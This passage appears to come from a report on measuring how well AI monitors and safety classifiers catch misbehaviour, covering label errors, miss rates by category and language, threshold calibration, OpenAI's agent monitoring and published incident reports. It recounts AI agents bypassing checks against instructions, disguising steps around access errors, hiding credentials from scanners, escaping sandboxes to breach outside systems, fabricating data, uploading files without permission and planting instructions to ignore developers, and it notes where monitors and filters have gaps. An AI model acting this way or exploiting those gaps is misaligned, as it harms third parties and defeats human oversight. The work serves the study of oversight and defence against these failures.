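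The transfer figures depend on uncertain labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies, about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a statement differently if it appears to be the model's own, 46% changed. Luikham compared an automatic judge with a person on 120 answers, and the two agreed on fabrication 85% of the time and on omission 82% of the time.

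Suppose a third of the supposed positives in a test are really role-play, confusion or something else. The measured recall is then an average over a mixture:

measured recall = 2/3 × recall on real deception + 1/3 × recall on everything else

With a measured recall of 60%, the recall on real deception could be anywhere from 40%, if the detector flags all the mislabelled cases, to 90%, if it flags none. The table shows the ranges for three measured recalls at a false alarm rate of 1%.

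| Measured recall | Recall on real deception | LR of a flag | LR of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40–90% | 40–90 | 0.61–0.10 |
| 80% | 70–100% | 70–100 | 0.30–0 |
| 95% | 93–100% | 93–100 | 0.08–0 |

As with a handful of known failures, the uncertainty affects the LR of no flag much more than the LR of a flag. But collecting more examples would not narrow these ranges, because the new examples would contain the same mixture. A measured recall of 95% looks safe in the table only because the table covers only cases where at least two-thirds of the positives are real. If Smith and colleagues are right that all of them might be reflexes or role-play, then even a detector with a measured recall of 100% could have any recall on strategic deception, including zero.

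Labelling errors among the honest examples also distort the LR. If 5% of the answers labelled honest are deceptive, a perfect detector will flag them and appear to have a false alarm rate of 5%. Its flags would then seem to have an LR of 20, even though they are conclusive.

### Investigating after an alarm

A developer can sometimes get a better label by investigating an action after a monitor has flagged it. Researchers call this model forensics. Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was confused and trying to make the program faster, requiring human approval for deletions may be enough to prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape oversight, it may look for a way around that rule, and the developer needs a stronger response.

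*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 study, tests a way of telling such cases apart in six environments where agents behave in worrying ways. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change the prompt or the environment to see which explanation predicts the model's behaviour. Because nobody knows the true cause, the investigators rely on several independent experiments supporting the same explanation.

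In one environment, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a program, but existing errors in the program blocked its work. Instead of fixing the errors, it sometimes bypassed the check despite instructions not to. It took this shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding effort. In another environment, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a test after reading a document about the consequences of high scores. It often took the document as an instruction to score low, so a test set that labelled this behaviour strategic sandbagging would have been wrong.

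Clearing a model of deliberate cheating is harder than finding a simple cause. The researchers found no evidence that Kimi believed it was acting against the user's wishes, but said that confounding factors limited their confidence. For example, suppose a model that knew it was cheating would try to hide it in half of all trials, and a confused model never would. Five independent trials with no attempt at hiding would have an LR of 1/32 for deliberate cheating, which is fairly strong evidence against it. But if the model recognised the test or was unable to hide its work, it might make no attempt in any trial even though it had cheated deliberately, and the LR would then be close to 1.

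The method also relies on written reasoning for its initial explanations, so it would be harder to use on a model that deceives without writing a plan. It can improve the labels only for actions somebody has already noticed, so it can't show how many deceptive answers a detector missed.

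## Miss rates across kinds of misbehaviour, harm categories and languages

Even when every label in a test is correct, a monitor can have high overall recall and still miss most cases of one kind. Suppose a test has 900 common cases, of which the monitor catches 98%, and 100 rare ones, of which it catches 40%. It catches 882 + 40 = 922 of the 1,000, so its overall recall is 92%, but 60 of its 78 misses are rare cases.

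Including fewer rare cases in the test makes overall recall look better. If the test had only 10 of them and the monitor caught 4, overall recall would rise to 97%, although the monitor is the same. Measuring recall on the rare cases separately would not help much, because catching 4 out of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the interval is 30% to 50%.

False alarm rates can vary between groups as much as miss rates do. Misses let harmful content or conduct through, and false alarms may block legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. Some groups have more of one error and others have more of both, so a developer needs both rates for each group.

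### Three categories of misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* divides misbehaviour into three categories. Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples) include harmful answers and insecure code. Sycophancy and bias (962 samples) covers cases where a misleading hint, such as a user claiming to be sure of a wrong answer, makes a model abandon the right one. Specification gaming (876 samples) means exploiting a loophole in the task, for example by writing notes aimed at an automatic reviewer. Half of all samples are harmless answers, each paired with a bad one.

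Examples of specification gaming were the hardest to collect. The researchers wrote prompts containing a loophole or a bad incentive, and kept an example only if two annotators agreed that the model had exploited it. The examples are therefore stand-ins, and are probably clearer than the cases a monitor would have to detect in real use.

The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-weight. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Safety violations were the easiest to catch across all 22 models. Sycophancy had a high miss rate but few false alarms, probably because its signs are spread throughout an answer.

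The researchers also put a few labelled examples in some monitors' prompts. The table averages the results for GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-14B.

| Category | Miss rate, no examples | Miss rate, with examples | False alarms, no examples | False alarms, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 18% | 10% | 42% | 49% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 34% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
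| Specification gaming | 22% | 22% | 54% | 48% |

These four monitors missed less gaming than sycophancy, but only because they flagged so many answers in the gaming category, including more than half of the harmless ones. When the monitors have no examples, a flag for gaming has a likelihood ratio (LR) of only about 1.4, compared with 3.4 for sycophancy, so ranking the two categories by miss rate alone would put them in the wrong order.

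Monitors also differ in which category they miss most often. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of safety violations and 18% of gaming, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% and 10%.

Adding examples to the prompt halved GPT-4o-mini's overall miss rate, from 36% to 18%, but raised its false alarm rate from 32% to 48%. With examples, DeepSeek-V3 missed more but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers conclude that changing the prompt mainly trades one error for the other. Qwen3-14B was an exception, as its false alarm rate fell from 39% to 29% while its miss rate stayed at 30%. On average, adding a few examples did not reduce misses in the two subtler categories.

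### Training on one category and testing on others

The researchers also tested whether a monitor trained on misbehaviour that is easy to collect could catch kinds that are hard to collect. They built a training set of 153,581 samples and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on all of it or on one part at a time. Training on safety violations in code cut the miss rate for that category from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Even after training on the full set, the model missed 70% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before fine-tuning.

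The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, are more mixed. The table shows how it did on specification gaming, which the paper treats as unseen in training.

| Trained on | Misses, gaming in code | False alarms, gaming in code | Misses, gaming in questions and answers | False alarms, gaming in questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 43% | 47% | 37% | 13% |
| Safety violations in code | 90% | 1% | 56% | 0.2% |
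| Safety violations in questions and answers | 44% | 19% | 35% | 2% |
| Sycophancy in questions and answers | 15% | 79% | 12% | 21% |

Even before training, the model could barely distinguish gaming code from harmless code. It flagged 57% of the gaming code and 47% of the harmless code, so a flag had an LR of about 1.2. Training on insecure code made it flag far less of everything, which raised its miss rate on gaming code from 43% to 90%. Training on sycophancy made it flag most of the code, both gaming and harmless.

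Training on harmful answers to questions did transfer to gaming, since it cut false alarms from 47% to 19% in code and from 13% to 2% in questions and answers while leaving miss rates almost unchanged. The researchers' conclusion that such training generalises poorly to gaming therefore seems too strong for this model. Still, no training set brought both the miss rate and the false alarm rate for gaming in code down to a usable level, and a developer without gaming examples would not know which training set to choose.

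### The same answers in 17 languages

Miss rates can be compared more cleanly across languages than across kinds of misbehaviour, because a tester can translate the same conversation into each language. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced a widely used test set of this kind, PolyGuardPrompts, and a training set, PolyGuardMix, both covering 17 languages.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small safety classifier built and tested for the company Astroware AI. The classifier reads a model's answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. The test has 1,709 conversations in each language, and about a sixth of them contain harmful answers.

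| Language | Miss rate | False alarm rate | LR of a flag | LR of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 20 | 0.05 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 18 | 0.06 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 15 | 0.08 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 15 | 0.08 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 9 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 6 | 0.25 |

Hindi speakers have the highest rates of both errors, with nearly five times as many misses as English speakers and almost three times as many false alarms. Chance can't explain the difference in misses. With about 284 harmful answers in each language, the 95% range for the Hindi miss rate is roughly 17% to 27%, far above the English rate.

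The real gaps may be larger than those measured on this benchmark, because Lenin and colleagues used the classifier's failures on it to write extra training examples. The average miss rate then fell from 31.7% to 7.5%. None of the benchmark's conversations appeared in the main training set, but a test that has guided training no longer shows how a classifier will do on new material.

The main training set had 1,055,192 conversations across all 17 languages. That total doesn't show whether Hindi had fewer examples or worse translations, or whether the base model had learned less Hindi. Total size explains little by itself. Another classifier, Shieldstral, had 54.1 million training examples but scored lower on a slightly different version of the test, although its developers had not tuned it to the benchmark's failures.

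Developers often report only an English score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on the company's earlier classifier for user requests, warns that a classifier can score well in English but much worse in other languages if nobody has trained or tested it in them. Chatbots themselves also tend to be weaker in those languages. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, MultiJail, found more unsafe outputs in languages with fewer resources. A speaker of such a language may therefore have both a less reliable chatbot and a less reliable filter.

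### Harms that general tests leave out

Tests translated from English mostly cover the same harms as the originals. Zhao and colleagues instead took rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions and generated examples directly in each of 13 language settings. Their benchmark contains plain requests that break a rule openly, disguised requests that break the same rule in professional or bureaucratic language, and borderline answers written by a model.

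Zhao and colleagues tested 11 existing classifiers and their own, BabelGuard. The second column below gives F1 on the translated requests in PolyGuardPrompts. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Classifier | F1, PolyGuardPrompts | Recall, plain requests | Recall, disguised requests | Recall, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.89 | 67% | 21% | 24% |
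| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.85 | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.86 | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 0.91 | 99% | 97% | 49% |

The four classifiers had similar F1 scores, but one caught 4% of disguised requests and another caught 97%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two, because only the last two received the relevant rule with each request. Some of the rules also cover how companies develop and deploy AI, which general-purpose classifiers were not designed to check. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels only 81.6% of the time on average, so some of the misses are debatable.

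BabelGuard's results show the effect of training data most directly. It trained on about 31,000 requests produced in the same way as the test requests, but on none of the benchmark's answers. It caught 97% of disguised requests and 49% of answers. The answers are harder in general, since gpt-oss-safeguard's recall also fell on them, by 28 percentage points, but BabelGuard's fell by 48.

BabelGuard had high recall, but it also wrongly flagged 19% of the harmless requests that resembled disguised ones, so a flag on this kind of request has a likelihood ratio of about 5. gpt-oss-safeguard missed more harmful requests, but its false alarm rate rounded to zero, so its flags were much stronger evidence.

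Neither *BabelSafe* nor PolyGuardPrompts includes Bengali, Swahili or Hausa, and Canadian French is the only regional variety that either treats separately. People who mix languages in one message may also have less protection. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's F1 fell from 0.85 on PolyGuardPrompts to 0.56 on a benchmark of such messages. PolyGuard-Qwen's fell less, from 0.89 to 0.81. The benchmarks contain different requests, so mixing languages may not account for the whole drop in either case.

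Miss rates also vary between collections of English answers. Lenin and colleagues trained a separate English classifier on 584,575 answers and tested it on six collections with the same thresholds. On WildGuardTest, it missed 30.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless ones. On Aegis 2.0, it missed 7.9% and wrongly flagged 27.0%. In a check of 3,107 errors from an intermediate version, about 19% were attributed to wrong labels in the benchmarks and 18% to differences over what counts as harmful. The remaining genuine errors included subtle help with everyday harms such as property crime, drugs and invasions of privacy.

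An average can also understate an improvement in particular categories. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes to recognise harmful requests, using the 86,800 training examples in WildGuardMix. Their more flexible probe raised F1 by 0.04 to 1.35 points over an ordinary linear probe across four language models, but accuracy in particular harm categories rose by up to 10% for some models. The test set had only 1,700 requests, and in a category with 50 requests, five changed verdicts could move accuracy by 10 points. They did not test their probe with little training data, where they expect it to need stronger safeguards against overfitting.

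Sometimes a monitor's decision rule makes it miss every case of a certain kind. The multilingual HaloGuard flags an answer only after three suspicious tokens in a row, so it can never flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens. The English version can flag an answer based on a single token. Lenin and colleagues point out that such short answers are rare in most test sets, so missing all of them hardly changes the overall score.

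### A threshold set on 51 safe transcripts

Dividing a test into groups also leaves less data for setting thresholds. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026), a comparison of probes and text-reading monitors, shows the risk. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on 89 transcripts, 51 of them safe, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1% or 5%. They then measured the actual rate on 483 other safe transcripts.

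With 51 safe transcripts, each one flagged adds 1/51, or about 2 percentage points, to the measured false alarm rate. That rate can only be 0%, 2.0%, 3.9%, 5.9% and so on, so keeping it within 1% requires a threshold above all 51 safe scores. A new safe transcript has a 1 in 52 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so a threshold just above the highest score gives an average false alarm rate of 1.9% on new transcripts. With an unlucky sample, that rate could easily be 5%.

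| Monitor | Actual rate, 1% target | Actual rate, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Probe, last token only | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| Probe, highest 16-token average | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe, learned weighting of tokens | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Eleven of the 12 rates exceeded their target. The 12 results are not independent, because every threshold came from the same 51 transcripts. If those transcripts happened to be unusually easy to recognise as safe, all the thresholds would be too low.

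The small sample is probably only part of the explanation. If the 51 transcripts had been independent and typical of the rest, a threshold that flagged two or three of them would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a rate as high as 19%. All 51 came from two kinds of attack, and some probably shared a prompt, so they may have contained less information than 51 independent transcripts would.

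If a probe's actual false-positive rate differs from its target, an LR calculated from the target will be wrong too. The first probe in the table caught 98.6% of harmful transcripts at a target false-positive rate of 5%. A developer who trusted that target would give the probe's flags an LR of about 20, but the measured LR is 5. Guan and colleagues handle this properly by reporting the actual false-positive rate beside each recall.

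A developer who sets the threshold above every safe transcript's score needs 299 independent safe transcripts to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1%. Ordinary traffic as a whole easily provides that many. But setting a separate threshold for each combination of 17 languages and ten topics would take about 51,000, all correctly labelled, so safe examples, which are usually plentiful, can also become scarce.

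### Reporting and repairing the gaps

The easiest remedy is to report the worst category next to the average. This would have exposed the 40% recall in the opening example, but it can also suggest a weakness that isn't there. Suppose a monitor has a true recall of 90% in each of 20 categories, and the test has ten cases of each. There is a 77% chance that at least one category will show a recall of 70% or less. Readers therefore need the number of cases and the confidence interval to interpret the worst figure.

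Requiring a minimum sample size for each group reduces the risk of being misled by chance differences. A tester needs about 200 real cases in each group to reliably distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 80%. But excluding smaller groups from the results would leave out those most likely to be poorly protected. It is better to publish a small group's result with its wide confidence interval, and to treat the minimum as a target for collecting more data.

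Separate thresholds can correct a classifier whose scores run too high or too low for one group. Lenin and colleagues don't set a separate threshold for each benchmark, because in deployment there is no way to tell which benchmark a request resembles. They found that per-benchmark thresholds would have inflated their average F1 by about three points. Separate thresholds for each language are easier to justify, since software can usually recognise the language of a message.

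A new threshold can't help much if the classifier barely separates harmful from harmless text in a language. If the Hindi scores follow two bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold until the Hindi miss rate matched the English 4.6% would raise the Hindi false alarm rate from 12.8% to about 41%. Raising the threshold instead to match the English false alarm rate would make the classifier miss about 41% of harmful Hindi answers. The developer could choose which error is more common, but Hindi speakers would still have much worse protection than English speakers. Partial pooling, described earlier for face recognition, would make a threshold based on few examples more stable, but would not improve the separation.

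Separating harmful answers from safe ones more accurately requires more or better training data, and adding examples of only one kind can lower recall. To reduce wrongful blocking, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. The false alarm rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe. They then paired each safe answer with a harmful answer to the same request, so that the classifier had to learn what distinguished them.

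Translation is the quickest way to get data for training and testing a classifier in a new language. It also makes comparisons between languages fair, because each is tested on the same conversations. Zhao and colleagues object that translation often loses local expressions and meanings that determine whether a text is harmful. A classifier trained and tested on translations could do well and still miss harmful text originally written in the language, much as a filter trained on generated data can learn its quirks. Translated examples seem a sensible start for training, but a developer needs to test on at least some original text in the language.

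### Where extra effort does most good

A developer with a limited budget still has to choose which gap to close first. In the opening example, raising recall on the 900 common cases from 98% to 99% would catch 9 more. Raising recall on the 100 rare ones from 40% to 50% would catch 10 more, and is probably easier because there is more room to improve. The usual argument for starting with common harms, that an improvement there protects more people, is stronger when the other harm is rarer. If there were only 10 rare cases, the same improvement would catch one more, so at equal cost the rare harm would have to be at least nine times as severe to deserve priority.

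Severity can easily differ by more than that. Help with a chemical weapon could do more damage than thousands of insulting answers. But nobody can measure severity weights precisely, and a developer can justify almost any priority by choosing them freely.

Frequency is also hard to measure, because developers often count only the harm that their monitors flag. If a monitor catches 98% of one harm and 40% of another, the second will look about two and a half times rarer relative to the first than it really is. A budget based on those counts would allocate too little to the harm that the monitor misses most often.

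The argument for focusing on common cases is weakest when someone is trying to get past the filter. An attacker who writes only English can have a request translated into Hindi and the answer translated back, so any attacker can exploit a gap in Hindi coverage. Against attackers, the filter needs similar recall for severe harms in every language the chatbot can use, however few people normally use that language. Focusing on common cases is easier to defend for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a sycophantic answer to a homework question.

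## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and the use of real incidents

A tester who has labelled cases of each kind of misbehaviour can compare how often a monitor misses each kind. But when OpenAI first described the monitor that reads its coding agents' work, it had no real cases in the most serious category. These agents write and run software inside the company. Some can see the code for the safeguards that restrict them and could try to change it, so a missed failure could also weaken those safeguards.

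### Five months without a top-level alert

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described the monitor as of March 2026. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of a session ending. It gave suspicious cases a category and a severity level, and people reviewed them.

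In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious failures such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues a hidden goal.

The moderate alerts were useful. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to get around it, disguising some of its steps, before it settled on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

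The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. If the monitor read 30 million transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of top-level alerts is 1 in 10 million by the 3/n rule. The rate of actual failures could be higher, depending on the monitor's recall. If each failure independently raises an alert with probability equal to the recall, the probability that N failures all go unnoticed is (1 − recall)ᴺ. The table gives the largest N for which that probability is at least 5%.

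| Recall on top-level failures | Most failures consistent with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Without a real case, OpenAI could estimate this recall only from stand-in examples. The monitor scored perfectly on a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledged that this test is easier than real use in several ways.

### Employee reports as a test of recall

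OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported through other channels. This is useful evidence of the monitor's recall because the employees found these cases without its help. By the recall bound given earlier, catching 10 out of 10 independent cases would support a recall of at least 74%.

Employee reports are an easy test for the monitor, because people report what they notice, and a monitor that reads every word will probably detect it too. Suppose 200 failures occur and employees report the 50 most conspicuous. If the monitor catches all 50 but only 30 of the other 150, it has flagged every reported case, but its recall is only 40%. The reports also can't show how well the monitor would work against an agent that was trying to avoid it.

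One reply is that the agent would first have to think of a way to avoid the monitor. Current models do much of their planning in written reasoning, which the monitor reads, and they seem to have little control over what they write there. A later incident at OpenAI supports this. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that hid a login credential from an automatic scanner. The model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

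The reply is fairly convincing for models that explain themselves so openly, but it includes no estimate of recall, and it would fail for a model that planned less in writing or wrote misleading reasons. It also depends on the monitor reading the agent's work at all.

### The July breach and gaps in coverage

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's monitor of written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but it was not running.

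The monitor's recall on this incident was therefore zero, however good it was at reading transcripts. A whole monitoring system's recall is the share of failures that occur where the monitor is running, multiplied by the monitor's recall on those failures. If half of all failures occur where the monitor is running and it recognises 95% of those, the system catches 47.5% of all failures.

OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. That figure covered internal use of coding agents, whereas the July agents were running a benchmark. If the share were 0.1%, that would be 30,000 of 30 million transcripts, and unusual setups may well produce more than their share of unusual failures.

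OpenAI's claim that the monitor it had deployed by the time of the report would have caught the activity is plausible, but the company made it with hindsight. Even if the claim is right, one caught incident shows only that the monitor's recall is at least 5%, at 95% confidence. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, also found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. By October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

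### The layered system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automatic layers, numbered 0 to 3: activation probes, a model that reviews transcripts, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. Staff then respond to what the layers find. As in Anthropic's two-stage filter, the probes use little compute and can run on everything, while an investigative agent uses far more and makes sense only for cases that already look suspicious.

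Suppose four filters run in sequence, each passing on 95% of real failures and 5% of harmless transcripts, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 10 million transcripts containing 10 failures, staff would receive about 8 failures and 63 false alarms. One such filter alone would send them about 500,000 false alarms.

The drawback is that recall falls from 95% to 81%. If each layer receives only what the previous one passed on, later layers can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped, so the chain's recall can't exceed that of its weakest layer. This is a reason to set a low threshold on the probes, even if they then pass on a lot of harmless traffic, because the later layers can remove false alarms.

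Real filters also tend to share some mistakes, which changes both figures. If the layers tend to miss the same failures, the chain loses fewer of them than in the example, because each layer will probably flag the failures that the previous one flagged. If the layers flag the same harmless transcripts, staff will receive more than 63 false alarms. A developer therefore has to test the whole chain as well as each layer.

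OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitoring. Recorded incidents are real, but the developers know what happened in them and may have changed the monitor in response. Simulated attacks stand in for real ones and are limited to what their designers thought of. An audit of ordinary traffic can find failures that nobody thought to simulate.

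OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) returns to the limits of such evidence. The company uses fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and it acknowledges that each has limits. For fixed tests, it discusses whether results carry over to real use and whether models recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, its results on fixed tests would look reassuring, and the developer would depend more on monitoring real use. The miss rate of that monitoring is unknown unless somebody checks the traffic it did not flag.

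### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts and flags 50,000, and reviewers find 20 real failures among the flagged transcripts. The developer then picks 5% of the other 950,000 at random, or 47,500 transcripts. Reviewers read them all and find no failures.

Each failure among the unflagged transcripts has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. If there are N such failures, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.95ᴺ. This drops below 5% when N reaches 59, so up to 58 failures may remain at 95% confidence. The monitor caught 20, so its recall on this traffic could be as low as 20/78, or about 26%.

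| Share of unflagged transcripts reviewed | Transcripts reviewed | Failures that may remain | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 298 | 6% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 58 | 26% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 28 | 42% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 13 | 61% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 4 | 83% |

The number of failures that may remain after a clean audit depends almost entirely on the share of unflagged transcripts reviewed, not on the size of the sample. If a developer reviewed 5% of 95 million unflagged transcripts, or 4.75 million, and found no failures, it could rule out 59 or more missed failures, but not 58. However, the monitor would probably have caught more failures in so much traffic. If it had caught 2,000, a clean audit would put its recall at 97% or higher. Random audits therefore work well for failures that are rare but numerous in total, and poorly for those that have occurred only a few times.

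If one failure were found in the sample, the best estimate would be that about 20 failures escaped the monitor, for a recall of roughly 50%. At 95% confidence, up to 92 might have escaped, so recall could be as low as 18%.

These figures assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake. If the reviewer recognises only half the failures in the sample, the chance of finding any particular one falls from 5% to 2.5%. A clean audit is then consistent with 118 remaining failures and a recall of about 14%.

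The reviewer's mistakes are likely to matter a great deal, because a developer would probably use a language model for most of the review, and that model may miss the same failures as the monitor. At ten minutes each, 47,500 transcripts would take one person about 7,900 hours to read, or roughly four years of work. If the model recognises 80% of failures overall but only 10% of those the monitor missed, there could still be about 597 failures after a clean audit, and recall could be as low as 3%. A developer can measure this weakness by hiding known failures among the transcripts, ideally ones that the monitor missed.

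A random sample is also an inefficient way to find failures, since most unflagged transcripts are harmless. The developer could instead devote half the review effort to the highest-scoring 5% of unflagged transcripts, reviewing half of them, and the rest to the remaining 95%. If failures tend to score just below the threshold, this will find many more of them. But reviewers would then read only 2.6% of the lower-scoring transcripts, and finding no failures there would be consistent with up to 112 failures, compared with 58 for the fully random sample. An agent that had learned to look harmless would also produce lower-scoring transcripts. A developer who wants a bound on recall therefore shouldn't give up too much of the random sample.

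### Using users' reactions to find unlisted failures

An auditor may also not recognise a failure because it isn't a known type. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, looked for such failures in ChatGPT conversations by examining how users reacted. Language-model judges searched for conversations in which a user became more upset or frustrated, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it.

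In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user complained of losing all their data. An auditor who read only the request and the code might well have missed it.

OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break its published rules in conversations where the user's mood worsened. When violations are rare, a worsening mood therefore has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 2. That is very weak evidence about any one conversation, but reviewers who chose these conversations would find about twice as many violations in the same number of reviews.

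Sheahan tested the judges on a set with a higher share of bad cases than real traffic. Newer models found more of the real problems, raised fewer false alarms and gave severity ratings closer to those of human experts. The judges would probably rank in the same order on real traffic, but a smaller share of their flags would be correct because bad cases are rarer there.

The method works only if a failure affects someone and that person visibly reacts, so it suits a chatbot with many users better than an agent that works alone for hours. It would miss sabotage that left the user satisfied.

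### How incidents become reference data

Failures that have already happened are the most realistic examples a developer can get, but the developer first has to learn of them. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a procedure for reporting such failures in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for review by safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, such as those involving other companies, take longer.

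The six reports covered a wide range of behaviour:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys, and fabricated earnings data when it could not get the real figures.
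- On two occasions, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software repository to pass messages between training samples that were meant to be separate.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, although their instructions allowed only local files.

If each of the six reports counts as its own type, every type appears once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will describe a new type is 100%. If the two reports about uploads count as one type, the estimate falls to 67%. Neither figure is reliable, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and may have favoured variety, but both are consistent with a catalogue that is far from complete.

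The dates suggest that incidents can go unnoticed for months. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October 2025. If OpenAI first observed it within the six months before the announcement, the company took more than four months to notice it.

How an incident was found also affects how a developer can use it. Any incident is useful for training, but, as with employee reports, only one found without the monitor can help measure its recall. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own incident this way. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems on 28 July 2026 and traced them to AI agents in a cybersecurity test. It would help if developers recorded how every incident was found.

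### Anthropic's search for incidents

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real companies' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

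Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This makes a large undiscovered set of similar incidents less likely, but it is weaker evidence of high recall than the size of the search suggests. Finding four known cases out of four would support a recall of at least 47% if the cases were independent. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had left it connected. If they count as one case, the bound falls to 5%. Anthropic also designed the search after learning what the incidents looked like.

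Comparing the two searches doesn't solve the problem either. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Applied here, the method multiplies the three incidents from the first search by the four from the second, then divides by the three that both found:

estimated total = 3 × 4 / 3 = 4

This suggests that no incidents are left to find, but the method assumes that finding an incident in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Both searches depended on evidence of internet access, so both could miss an incident that left no such evidence. Both would also miss a different kind of failure, such as a model quietly doing poor work.

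### Replaying an incident

Researchers can get many transcripts from a single incident by reconstructing the situation and running it again. AISI's case shows why this can work even for a failure that is rare overall. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these occurred in the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and only one in the other 79 runs. At 21%, researchers would need about 1,200 runs to collect 250 examples.

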